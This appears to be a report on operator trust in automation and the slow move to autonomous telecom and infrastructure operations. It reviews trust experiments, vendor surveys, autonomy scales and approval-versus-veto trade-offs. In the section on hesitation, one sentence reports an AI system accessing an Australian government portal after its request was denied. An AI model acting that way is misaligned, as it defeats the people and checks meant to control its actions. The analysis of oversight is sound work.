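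Asking people to correct a system can lower their trust in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants review software that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the software less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. It made no difference whether they believed the software was learning from them. Making corrections did not lower trust when the task was to choose the words that best showed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Adjusting an output to one's preference may feel like control, while fixing a plain error, as engineers do when they correct a diagnostic tool all day, draws attention to the error.

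People do not always distrust algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This finding is compatible with evidence of distrust if people start with fairly high expectations of algorithms and lower them sharply after seeing mistakes. Lee and See describe the same pattern in automation, where people who expect perfection stop using a system once they find it imperfect.

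### From students to trained operators

Much of this evidence comes from students or members of the public, who used a system briefly and risked little. Operators work with the same equipment for years, have training and procedures, and may have to explain a failure afterward. In one comparison that Lee and See cite, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, apparently because the pilots were more familiar with it. The students were more confident in their own abilities. A study of students could therefore overstate how reluctant professionals are to rely on automation.

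Few experiments have tested certified professionals. One of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analyzed tested certified air traffic controllers. An aid that was right 67% of the time made almost no difference to their performance, while one that was right 75% of the time gave a moderate, statistically significant benefit. These results are consistent with a threshold somewhere below 70%, but two comparisons can't establish one.

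Controllers don't always act the way they talk about trust. Kelly and colleagues quote a controller who said a proposed tool "would never be trustworthy again if it failed." That reaction is stronger than the pasteurization model would predict, since trust recovers in the model. Yet European controllers had come to rely on a short-term conflict alert, which warns of aircraft getting too close, despite its known reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues concluded that controllers will trust imperfect automation if they understand its limits and can clearly see its benefits. In a Dutch survey from around 2000, more than 60% of controllers disagreed with the statement that they did not trust new technology, while managers tended to expect them to distrust it.

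Errors lower people's trust in automation, predictable errors lower it less, and people who are confident doing the work manually use automation less. These patterns appear in several kinds of work, so they probably apply to trained operators too. The specific numbers are much less likely to apply, because they depend on the task, how serious errors are and how long people have used the system.

### Air traffic controllers at work

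Experienced operators can trust a tool in some situations and distrust it in others. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and talked with 12 controllers and with college instructors. They describe trust as having "contours", like the lines on a map that separate high ground from low. A competent controller knows where a tool is dependable and what to do where it isn't.

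Two controllers described problems with tools they still used. One said that at least half of the possible conflicts a tool displayed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that controllers had to get good at weeding these out. The other said 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but watched it more closely and did not fully trust it in situations where it had caught them out before.

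Controllers work in shift teams called watches, whose members learn to trust one another's skills and exchange tips about the equipment. Different watches use the same tools in somewhat different ways. Using the automation safely therefore depends partly on the team's shared knowledge, which a company could lose by replacing the tool or breaking up the team.

This account explains behavior that a single trust rating would hide. A controller who ignores half of a tool's alerts in one situation and follows nearly all of them in another might rate the tool 6 out of 10, and so might a colleague who mildly doubts everything it does. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI tools can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognize where the tools fail.

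They did not test whether the controllers were right about where the tools fail, and a controller who confidently dismisses an alert as false may one day dismiss a real one. The tools they studied mainly give warnings, which a controller has time to assess. When software acts within seconds, an operator has no chance to use knowledge of where it fails during the event, so the operating company would have to apply that knowledge beforehand by restricting the conditions in which the software may act. Operators also need time to learn where a tool fails, and a software update can abruptly change this.

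### Whether explanations help

Sellers and researchers often propose explanations as a way to increase trust. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made a system seem more transparent and raised users' trust in it. But they also cite work in which users who did not find an explanation meaningful thought the system was less accurate than it was.

Higher trust is an improvement only if the operator trusted the system too little to begin with, and even then it may lead the operator to accept more wrong answers. In an invented example, a diagnostic tool gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and an engineer decides whether to accept each one.

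| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 60 | 5 |
| Persuasive explanation | 80 | 8 |
| Informative explanation | 80 | 2 |

Both explanations make the engineer accept more answers, and a questionnaire would probably show that both raised trust. Only the informative one makes the engineer better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The persuasive one adds 20 good decisions and three bad ones, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one. To tell the two explanations apart, a company has to record what engineers do when the tool is wrong, and it needs enough wrong answers to do so.

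Some explanations seem to help operators calibrate their trust. Kelly and colleagues describe research on naval command systems in which operators could see how the software reached its decisions and dealt with uncertainty. The operators neither trusted it blindly nor questioned every decision, and the explanations helped them predict when it would be right. In separate experiments on telling friendly forces from enemies, students did better when researchers told them the conditions in which an automated aid was likely to make errors.

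Showing operators how certain an automated aid is isn't always enough for them to use it well. In the experiment in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a fairly accurate aid gave its judgment and an estimate of its certainty. Participants still used it poorly, combining its judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

Operators may gain more from learning where a tool fails than from reading an explanation of each answer. For example, a fluent explanation of a wrong ranking from BiAn could mislead an engineer. An engineer who remembers that BiAn is less accurate in high-risk incidents knows to check its ranking in those cases, even if the explanation sounds convincing.

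## Whether lack of trust is what holds adoption back

Engineers who distrust a system may refuse to let it act alone, but a system may also go unused because the company can't afford it or can't connect it to accurate network records. Sellers of automation often blame a lack of trust. Ekbatani (2025), in *Architecting Autonomous Telco Networks*, writes that most telecom companies aren't ready to deploy at scale and that "the roadblock isn't technology – it's trust." Ekbatani is a marketing manager at Amdocs, which sells software to telecom companies. Amdocs's own survey fits a different explanation better.

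### The binding-constraint test

A factor is a binding constraint on adoption if easing it alone would increase adoption. Suppose a telecom company has 100 routine tasks that software might take over. Its network records are good enough for the software to do 40 of them, and its engineers would trust the software with those 40 and 10 others. The company automates 40 tasks, and more trust would not increase that number.

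Now suppose the engineers' preferences are unrelated to the quality of the records. Then only about 20 tasks have both good records and the engineers' trust. If the engineers came to trust the software with everything, the company could automate 40. It could also automate 40 if trust stayed the same and it improved its records to cover 80 tasks. Both factors limit automation in this case, so it would be wrong to call either one the only obstacle.

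The answer also depends on what counts as adoption. A company can buy a system, run it with human approval, or let it act alone, and distrust might prevent only the last. Trust also depends on the other factors, because better records make the software more accurate and give engineers a reason to trust it.

Most surveys ask people which obstacles they face, which does not establish whether lack of trust is what holds adoption back. A company may truthfully report that it lacks both money and trust, even though more trust would not lead it to adopt autonomous systems until it had the money.

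### The Riverbed survey

*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on the news site Help Net Security, reports that 90% of companies want AI agents to bring them closer to autonomous IT operations within two years. Yet 77% say their organization hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Only 41% say their IT environment is prepared, and 51% say they lack enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability.

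The figures come from Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring networks and applications. According to *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026), Riverbed surveyed 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries. Riverbed asked about IT operations in general, so the answers may not apply to telecom networks or power grids.

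If the 90% and the 77% both cover the whole sample, at least 67% of respondents gave both answers, even though the two sound contradictory. Pogorelec explains that most companies want AI to propose work while people oversee the key decisions. Many of the hesitant companies may therefore already have the arrangement they want.

Some of the findings changed as they spread. The press release headline, reprinted in The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), states that 77% "require" human approval, but a company can hesitate and still go ahead. Kobie's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (2026) reports that one in five organizations runs automated IT operations, but Lagonsin reports that the average organization has automated 19% of its operations, which could be true even if every organization has automated something.

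Riverbed also asked about obstacles to adoption. Security and compliance came first at 55%, followed by the risk of disrupting operations at 45%, lack of trust in AI's decisions at 39% and skills gaps at 37%. Lack of trust is a common concern but not the leading one, although people who fear disruption may also distrust the software.

In *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less*, Mousicos (2026) reports that 63% of Riverbed's respondents increased their AI spending even as hesitation rose by 4 points. Lack of trust therefore doesn't seem to limit how much companies spend on AI, but it could still limit what they let the AI do.

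### Similar attitudes, opposite headlines

Two weeks before Riverbed's results came out, Cisco, which sells network equipment and AI tools for managing it, reported a survey that seemed to find the opposite. Cisco and the research firm Omdia surveyed 1,000 IT and network leaders, and 80% were comfortable giving AI a "high or fully autonomous role" in network operations (Desmond, 2026, *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*). The 80% consists of 56% who would do so only if a person approved the actions and 24% who would let AI act without human oversight.

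So about 76% were not comfortable with AI acting without oversight, nearly the same as Riverbed's 77%. The two companies appear to have found similar attitudes but headlined different numbers. Desmond also reports that 82% would let AI make some kinds of changes to a live network on its own. An engineer could, without contradiction, let software restart a failed monitoring program, insist on approving any change to how traffic flows, and describe the company as hesitant.

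Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) presents the results under the heading "The Autonomy Consensus Already Happened." It also lists the conditions respondents set, including approval gates, policy limits and a way to override the AI.

Other surveys worded the question differently. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, asked about agents that need no human oversight. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked whether companies let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*).

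| Sponsor | Sample | What respondents reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Riverbed | 1,200 business and IT staff, 2026 | Their organization hesitates to let AI make operational decisions without approval | 77% | Lagonsin |
| Cisco | 1,000 IT and network leaders, 2026 | They are comfortable with high or full autonomy, including autonomy with human approval | 80% | Desmond |
| Cisco | Same sample | They are comfortable with AI acting without human oversight | 24% | Desmond |
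| Gartner | 360 IT application leaders, 2025 | They are considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no oversight | 15% | Gartner |
| VentureBeat | 140 readers and panel members, August 2026 | They allow some unreviewed changes or are building toward them (agent-deploying companies only) | 56% | Plumb |

### What companies do

Companies that express hesitation may still let software act. Desmond reports that 51% of Cisco's respondents use AI agents that take corrective action on live networks. In one place, Cisco's summary describes the 51% as a share of organizations that already use AI. About three-quarters of the sample use AI, so the figure would then be about 38% of the whole sample.

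Other surveys also found a good deal of unsupervised action. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI can act on its own. Dynatrace (2026), another seller of monitoring software, surveyed 919 senior leaders responsible for AI agents and reported that people check 69% of the agents' decisions, leaving nearly a third unchecked.

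Stated plans are also unreliable. *AI and Automation Fall Short of Sysadmin Expectations* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a report by the software company Action1, which found that system administrators use AI less than they had predicted two years earlier.

VentureBeat's figure includes companies that plan to allow unreviewed changes as well as those that already do. In August 2026, 32% of companies with autonomous agents already allowed them in low-risk cases, and another 24% were building toward it. The combined 56% was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

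A swing that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, because VentureBeat surveyed two separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members. But the change in respondents' seniority doesn't explain it, because Plumb reports a similar fall, from 88% to 61%, among people with the final say on AI purchases.

Researchers seldom observe operators refusing outright to use automation, as the paper-mill operators did with their automatic controllers. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to find systems that companies have installed, connected and tested, and count how many the operators keep switched off.

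### How many telecom companies have reached each level

Telecom companies rate themselves on TM Forum's scale, which runs from Level 0 (manual operation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). At Level 4, the network makes most decisions itself. According to Fierce Network, 21% of respondents to TM Forum's latest survey put their company at Level 3 or above overall, compared with 19% a year earlier. With 125 respondents, two percentage points is two or three people, so the survey can't show whether the industry advanced.

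*A regional guide to autonomous networks progress* (Webb, 2025) gives TM Forum's most detailed breakdown, based on a survey conducted between February and April 2025. The survey had no respondents from China, which many in the industry consider a leader in network automation. Several other organizations have also made estimates, including IBM (*Navigating autonomous networks*, IBM Institute for Business Value) and the mobile industry's research group (*GSMA Intelligence*, TelecomLead).

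| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TM Forum, early 2025 (Webb) | 141 people at 91 companies | Level 0: 12%; Level 1: 36%; Level 2: 31%; Level 3: 17%; Level 4: 4% |
| TM Forum, March 2026 (Fierce Network) | 125 people at 80 companies | Level 3 or above: 21% |
| IBM and TM Forum, 2025 (IBM Institute for Business Value) | 200 executives in six countries | Level 3: 22%; Level 4: 6%; average level 1.9 |
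| GSMA Intelligence, 2026 (TelecomLead) | Telecom companies | Level 2 or below: more than two-thirds |
| Accenture (Fierce Network) | Telecom companies | Level 0 or 1: 79% |

Most of these surveys put between a fifth and a third of companies at Level 3 or above. Accenture's result is much lower, since Webb found only 48% at Levels 0 and 1. NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* reports 88% of organizations at Levels 1 to 3, but only about a quarter of its 1,000 responses came from telecom operating companies.

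### The dispute over self-ratings

Estimates disagree partly because some ratings cover a company's whole network and others cover only selected parts. Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analyzes 45 telecom companies' self-assessments of particular uses of automation that they chose to test. The average score reached 3.7 in 2025, yet most companies were still at Level 1 or 2 across their whole networks. An earlier Bain survey found 20% reporting Level 4 or 5 in selected parts of the network, which is compatible with only 4% or 6% reporting Level 4 overall. Webb suspects that even the 4% had a single part of their network in mind.

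Some people in the industry accuse companies of exaggerating how automated their networks are. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet, which sells network automation software, calls the public claims "spin doctoring." He says companies publicly place themselves between Levels 3 and 4, but one extremely large North American carrier has privately acknowledged being between Levels 1 and 2. His colleague Gabriele Di Piazza argues that automating one function, such as power monitoring, doesn't make a network Level 4. Blue Planet benefits if carriers believe they have a long way to go, though carriers also benefit from looking advanced.

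Outside checks cover only part of the field. Bain & Company counts around 40 assessments from 13 companies that TM Forum has validated and the companies have shared publicly. TM Forum found its rating tool too subjective and is improving it.

If the ratings are inflated, companies have adopted less automation than they claim, but distrust isn't necessarily the reason. A company at Level 1 has automated only specific, repetitive tasks. Its engineers may not yet have a system capable enough that they need to decide whether to trust it.

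### Rival explanations

In June 2025, Amdocs and the research firm Heavy Reading surveyed 84 people at telecom companies. Of these, 47% said their companies already ran autonomous operations in specific parts of their networks, while 64% said their companies did not plan to deploy closed-loop automation for another two to three years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have given both answers, perhaps about different parts of their networks.

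In an Amdocs survey, 55% of respondents said the biggest challenge in adopting AI for operations was the old software they use to run networks and handle billing. Ekbatani's argument that lack of trust delays adoption draws on a question about which methods companies use to establish trust in AI decisions. That question presupposes that companies need to build trust, and the answers can't show that a lack of it is what delays them.

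TM Forum's regional survey supports the same conclusion. Lack of trust was not among the top three challenges in any region, although some respondents who said AI technology was immature may have meant that they didn't trust it. Respondents rated integration across different parts of the network as the most serious challenge overall. Lack of budget was among the top three in four of the six regions, and lack of skills was among the top three in Europe. Respondents in other regions named immature standards or the lack of a clear path to Level 4.

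Poor data can prevent automation even when engineers trust the software. Telecom executives told IBM that their networks produce plenty of data, but much of it is poor quality or isolated in separate systems. Susan White of Netcracker, another software vendor, told Fierce Network that a company whose inventory systems hold conflicting data will give its AI agents incorrect information. In Riverbed's survey, only 17% had a unified view across their networks, applications, devices and cloud services.

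Companies may also stop automating because going further isn't worthwhile. IBM found that many parts of networks stay at Level 3 because data gaps or regulation outweigh the extra return from Level 4. "It doesn't make sense to force Level 4 everywhere," Roberto Kung of Orange told IBM's researchers. RCR Wireless' *Rethinking the race to Level 4* (2025) likewise questions whether companies need full autonomy in every part of the network.

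Security and liability can matter even when engineers trust the software. A company might believe its software makes fewer mistakes than its engineers and still require human approval, so that a named person is responsible for each change. Cathal Kennedy, acting technology chief of the Telenor group, said at an industry conference that governments take an interest because much of the work is critical. He added that people must always be able to oversee the system and change what it does.

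The best evidence that attitudes hold back adoption comes from Bain & Company's earlier survey. Technology chiefs cited outdated systems more often than any other technical obstacle, but the company describes organizational inertia as a more frequent problem. Leaders at a TM Forum conference called cultural resistance the main hurdle. Such resistance can include distrust, but also worry about jobs or reluctance to change familiar procedures.

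Distrust is hard to separate from technical obstacles to adoption. In Bain & Company's self-assessments, companies rated themselves 3.9 on average for optimizing energy use but only 1.9 for managing changes to network equipment and settings. Distrust could explain the gap, since a bad change can take down part of a network. But Bain & Company attributes it to old systems from many vendors and data scattered across departments, which would also make changes harder to automate.

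Many telecom companies lack the data, connections or money to use more autonomous systems, so on this evidence, lack of trust probably isn't the main constraint for most of them. It is more likely to hold back a company that already has a working system and must decide whether to let it act alone.

The surveys can't settle whether lack of trust holds adoption back, partly because their sponsors often identify a problem that their own products address. Riverbed and Dynatrace, for example, sell monitoring software and found that companies need better monitoring. They may be right, but they chose the survey questions, which could have influenced the results.

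### Managers and technical specialists

People who work directly with these systems tend to be more cautious than those who plan and pay for them. In its previous survey, Riverbed (2025) found that 42% of business leaders thought their organization was fully prepared for AI projects, compared with 25% of technical specialists. In 2026, 42% of all respondents were highly confident in their organization's AI governance, but only 36% of specialists were.

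Pogorelec reports that specialists favor supervision more than leaders do and are less likely to expect autonomous IT to become the way their company operates. Leaders put more weight on security and compliance as obstacles, while specialists more often mention fragmented tools.

Specialists work with the data every day and rate its quality lower than leaders do, so they may be more cautious because they know more. But they may also be more confident in their own manual work, and that kind of confidence made participants in the pasteurization experiments less willing to use automation. Managers who overrule specialists will cause misuse if the specialists are right about the data, but the specialists' caution is disuse if they are too attached to manual work. Riverbed's survey can't show which is the case because it didn't compare opinions with how well the systems performed.

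### Hesitation as sound judgment

Hesitation can be a reasonable response to missing evidence. Dynatrace concludes that companies are stalling because they can't yet govern, validate or safely scale AI, not because they doubt it. Pogorelec makes a similar argument about the 51% who lack enough oversight of their agents. A company that can't see how its agents perform has a good reason to keep a person approving their actions.

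Testing before deployment doesn't always supply the missing evidence. Among VentureBeat's respondents whose companies test AI before release, 61% said that at least once in the past year, an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. This is a good reason not to remove human approval just because a system has passed its tests, although the figure doesn't show how often such failures happen, and a human reviewer might have missed the same errors.

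Evidence about older automation may not apply to AI agents either. Di Piazza says telecom companies could validate earlier machine-learning systems over time, but generative AI can invent information or compound its own errors, so companies have to build trust again from the start. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request had been denied. Pearce asks how much autonomy a company can safely give an agent if it can't prove what the agent did, why, and whether the agent stayed within its limits.

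If this view is right, distrust could still pass the binding-constraint test, because persuading engineers to trust an unproven system would increase adoption, though it would also increase misuse. Better evidence would be a safer way to raise adoption, and at least one carrier uses evidence to decide what to automate. Michael Hanson of Verizon told IBM that the company keeps people in the loop for decisions that aren't yet predictable. Once its data show that an action consistently produces the right result, Verizon lets the software carry it out and monitors the outcome.

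Companies can also use this argument to excuse too much caution. They can always ask for more evidence, and algorithm aversion may lead their staff to discount the evidence they get. Waiting also has drawbacks, and without automated action a problem may not get careful human attention. Cisco reports that companies close 46% of network alerts without investigating them.

Good results with AI have not reduced hesitation so far. Mousicos reports that 91% of companies in Riverbed's survey said their AI projects had met or exceeded their goals for return on investment, up from 87% in 2025, while hesitation rose. That hesitation may be reasonable. Many of those returns may come from systems whose work people still check, so they are weak evidence of what the systems would do alone.

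A company could find out which explanation applies by requiring engineers to approve the system's actions, then recording every proposal they reject or correct and every bad action they miss. If mistakes turn out to be rare and easy to reverse, and engineers still insist on approving everything, distrust is holding the company back. If nobody knows how often the system is wrong, the company needs that record before it can tell whether its engineers are too cautious.

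## Levels of autonomy in infrastructure

A company that knows how often its software makes mistakes still has to decide how much the software may do on its own. Software that acts alone can act after a countdown, act and then report, or act without reporting. Engineers have used numbered levels to describe such differences since the 1970s, and the telecom, rail and aviation industries now each have their own scale.

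### Ten levels from undersea robotics

The best-known scale comes from research on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. In one system of the period, at MIT, an operator could set a robot arm to unscrew a nut by itself, and could take back control by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share such work. Their table of ten levels took up three pages, and later authors usually condense it to something like this:

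| Level | What the computer does | Who can start the action |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The person |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The computer, after approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer, unless the person vetoes |
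| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer |

At Level 5, the computer acts only after a person approves, so the arrangement is human-in-the-loop. Level 6 is human-on-the-loop: the computer acts unless someone objects in time, so an operator who is busy elsewhere has in effect agreed. From Level 7 upward, the person learns of an action only afterward, if at all, but Level 7 can also be human-on-the-loop if the action is slow enough for a person to interrupt.

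The person decides at both Level 4 and Level 5, but agreeing takes less effort at Level 5. At Level 4, an engineer who agrees still has to enter the commands. At Level 5, she can agree with one click, while disagreeing means working out another remedy herself.

Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. The scale in the 1978 report was never meant to help designers choose a level, though critics complained that it gave no such guidance.

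### Four stages instead of one line

The ten levels mostly describe how a person and a computer choose an action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) widened the scheme to four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These nearly match the monitor, analyse, decide and execute steps of 3GPP's control loop. Each stage can have its own level, and the degree of automation rises when the machine does more work within a stage or takes on later stages.

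Analysis is highly automated in BiAn, Alibaba's diagnostic tool, but engineers still make the decision and isolate the router themselves. With a remote-controlled circuit breaker, by contrast, the operator does all the analysis and a motor does the switching.

Companies often have good reasons to automate analysis and keep action manual. A wrong diagnosis does no harm until someone acts on it, so an engineer has a chance to catch it. Diagnostic software also needs only to read network data, while software that acts needs permission to change equipment, so a fault or an intruder could cause harmful changes.

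Even when an engineer takes the action manually, their judgment may not be independent of the automation. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. If BiAn leaves the faulty router off its list, an engineer who starts from that list may take longer to suspect that router than one who starts from the raw alerts.

### TM Forum's levels for telecom networks

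The telecom industry's autonomy scale also divides the work by task. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) lists five tasks: awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent. The first four resemble the four stages. Intent means setting the goal, such as a minimum quality for video calls.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
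| 1: Assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2: Partial | Software | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3: Conditional | Software | Software | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4: High | Software | Software | Software | Software | Shared |
| 5: Full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

"Shared" is vague. In a similar 3GPP table, which appears in iTecSpec's *5 Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, how people and software collaborate depends on the scenario. A Level 3 system could therefore suggest actions, wait for approval or allow a veto, and a buyer can't tell from the level alone what the system does if no operator responds.

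The definitions have also changed since TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019) introduced the levels. In that paper, people did all the analysis at Level 2, whereas in the 2024 version software shares it. The 2019 paper also set goals for repair time: weeks at Level 0, days at Level 1, hours at Level 2, minutes at Level 3, seconds at Level 4, and no service failures at all at Level 5. Software can restore a service in seconds if another route exists, but a house whose only cable is broken has to wait for a crew at any level.

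Levels 1 to 4 apply only to "select scenarios", while Level 5 applies to all scenarios. A scenario combines one kind of work with one part of the network, such as managing faults in the radio network that connects phones to masts. An assessor chooses a scenario and then scores it. A company can therefore reach Level 4 in one scenario while engineers do most of its other work by hand.

Telecoms Tech News (2026) reports that in June 2026, NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, and the equipment maker Ericsson earned the country's first Level 4 validation from TM Forum. It covers one service on NBN Co's fixed wireless network, which connects homes by radio. In some weather the atmosphere bends radio signals and degrades the connection. The system predicts this, isolates the cause, and applies a fix that it can roll back automatically. The validation does not cover how NBN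 Co handles a broken fiber or a failed router.

Other claims are just as narrow. According to CCS Insight's *Practical AI-Powered Network Innovations at DTW Ignite 2025* (2025), the Brazilian carrier Vivo reached Level 4 in creating and planning its transmission network. That is useful, but customers may not notice any difference during an outage.

People keep some authority even in a Level 4 scenario. TM Forum's blueprint for fault management automates everything except necessary site visits and the review of high-risk commands. If a person must approve those commands, part of a "highly autonomous" system is human-in-the-loop. Ericsson says NBN Co's system needs no human intervention "in the standard operational flow", a phrase that doesn't specify who handles other cases. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 telecom companies, found none that had removed human review of exceptions.

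### Trains and aircraft

Urban railways use grades of automation from 0 to 4. At Grade 0 the driver relies on sight, without automatic protection. On London's Victoria line, which runs at Grade 2, the driver closes the doors and starts the train, which then drives itself to the next station. Grades, like telecom levels, can apply to part of a system. The Paris metro, for example, runs driverless trains on only some of its lines.

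EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI systems by how much authority the user hands over. At Level 1 the software assists, but the user makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2 the software can choose and carry out actions while the user keeps full oversight and remains accountable. At Level 3 the software has full authority, either with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or with no user involved (3B). EASA's first guidance covered only Level 1, and a second issue added Level 2. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to Level 3 in a draft that was open for comment until August.

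| Scale and level | Who decides | Who can intervene | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM Forum 3 | People and software | The engineers involved | Not specified |
| TM Forum 4 | Software, toward goals it shares with people | Staff who handle exceptions | Not specified |
| TM Forum 5 | Software, including its goals | Not specified | Not specified |
| Rail 1 | Driver, with automatic protection against some errors | Driver | Seconds |
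| Rail 2 | Software between stations; driver at stations | Driver in the cab | Seconds |
| Rail 3 | Software | Attendant on the train | Seconds to minutes, depending on where the attendant is |
| Rail 4 | Software | Remote control center | Seconds by remote command; minutes if staff must reach the train |
| EASA 1 | User | User | Before any action, since the user takes it |
| EASA 2 | User, or software under the user's direction | User | At any time |
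| EASA 3A | Software | Remote supervisor | Depends on the alert and the connection |
| EASA 3B | Software | No user | No intervention by a user |

The rail times are rough estimates. None of the three scales defines a level by how many seconds a person needs to intervene, although a right to intervene is useless if the person can't act in time. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's draft, explains that the remote supervisor at Level 3A intervenes when the system raises an alert. Such a supervisor can't correct an error the system doesn't detect, unless something else reveals it.

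The same number also means different things in different industries. A Grade 4 train can run with no staff on board, while people still handle exceptions in a Level 4 telecom scenario. People make the decisions at TM Forum's Level 2, but software may make them under supervision at EASA's Level 2.

### Matching oversight to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen assign four unnumbered modes of oversight to different kinds of infrastructure work. They would fully automate routine operation and physical stabilization that is too fast for people. For predictive maintenance and steady operation, they would put a human on the loop, who can take over if the software misreads a fault. Restoring or reconfiguring a service needs a human in the loop, because an error could do major harm.

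One approach reserves human-in-command, in which people set only the goals and limits, for crises such as a large blackout or a cyberattack. Someone then has to answer politically and legally for decisions such as which districts get power first.

One proposal is to choose the level of autonomy based on the complexity and risk of the task, the consequences of an error, and how quickly the system must respond. Other factors are legal and ethical requirements, the load on the operator's attention, and the respective strengths of people and AI. Under this proposal, hospitals would keep a human in the loop by default, while full automation or a human on the loop would be acceptable for routine work in space, where signals take time to arrive.

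They argue for keeping people involved in a crisis, even though stress narrows attention and leads to more misjudgments, because AI may fail when events go beyond what its designers modeled. They therefore want companies to invest in simulations and exercises, so that operators have practiced taking over before they have to.

Sharma and Pursiainen don't say how to weigh the criteria when they conflict. For example, rerouting power around an overloaded line calls for human approval because it is a reconfiguration. But it may also prevent a cascading failure, which calls for full automation if people are too slow. The decision then has to depend on how much time is available, which can shrink from 20 minutes to one if a second line fails.

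### One overloaded line under five arrangements

Suppose a power line trips and a neighboring line has to carry more power than it can sustain. The neighboring line will fail in 20 minutes unless someone switches equipment at a substation to reroute some of the power.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers today handle such congestion by combining their own expertise with live data and forecasts, then testing remedies manually in a simulator. The table compares this with four more automated arrangements, using invented times.

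| Arrangement | Level on the ten-level scale | What the operator sees | Response time | If the operator doesn't respond |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Manual | 1 | An alarm, the load on the line and a simulator | 10 min | The line fails |
| Advice | 2–4 | One or more remedies with their simulated effects | 5 min | The line fails |
| Approval | 5 | One remedy, ready to run | 2 min 10 s | The line fails |
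| Veto | 6 | The same remedy with a two-minute countdown | 2 min 10 s | The software acts |
| Full automation | 7–10 | A report afterward, or nothing | 10 s | The software acts |

In manual work, the operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, eight to find a remedy and one to send the commands. When software gives advice, the operator finds a remedy in three minutes instead of eight. When the software needs the operator's approval to act, it finds a remedy in ten seconds, and the operator takes one minute to notice the proposal and another to check it. When the software acts unless the operator vetoes the remedy, the countdown also lasts two minutes. Under full automation, the software acts without a countdown.

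GridOptions works at the advice step. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission company has deployed in a control room. It shows evidence for and against several options, instead of one recommendation that the operator can only accept or reject. Its designers hope this will keep operators from relying on it too much or too little.

With 20 minutes available, all five arrangements save the line if the operator responds. With four minutes, manual work and advice are too slow. With one minute, only full automation is fast enough.

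Approval and veto take equally long in this example, because a countdown that allows a real check has to last as long as the check. They differ when the operator doesn't respond, for example because they are on the phone about another fault. Suppose operators miss 5% of the software's proposals and the software is wrong 2% of the time. In 1,000 overloads, approval would let 50 lines fail because nobody answered. A veto arrangement would save 49 of those lines and let one wrong action through. If operators who do respond catch the same errors either way, approval is better only if that one action does more harm than 50 failed lines.

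A wrong switching action could do that much harm if it started a cascade. The calculation also assumes that missed proposals and software errors are unrelated. But a major disturbance could cause both, by overwhelming the operator with alarms and putting the grid in a state the software handles badly.

### What a level leaves out

Two systems often have no clear order of autonomy, although a numbered scale implies that they do. One system is clearly more automated than another only if it does at least as much at every stage and more in at least one. BiAn does far more analysis than fast reroute, the routers' automatic switch to a stored path, but only fast reroute acts. Giving each a single score requires an assumption about how much analysis counts relative to action, and the buyer may not share it.

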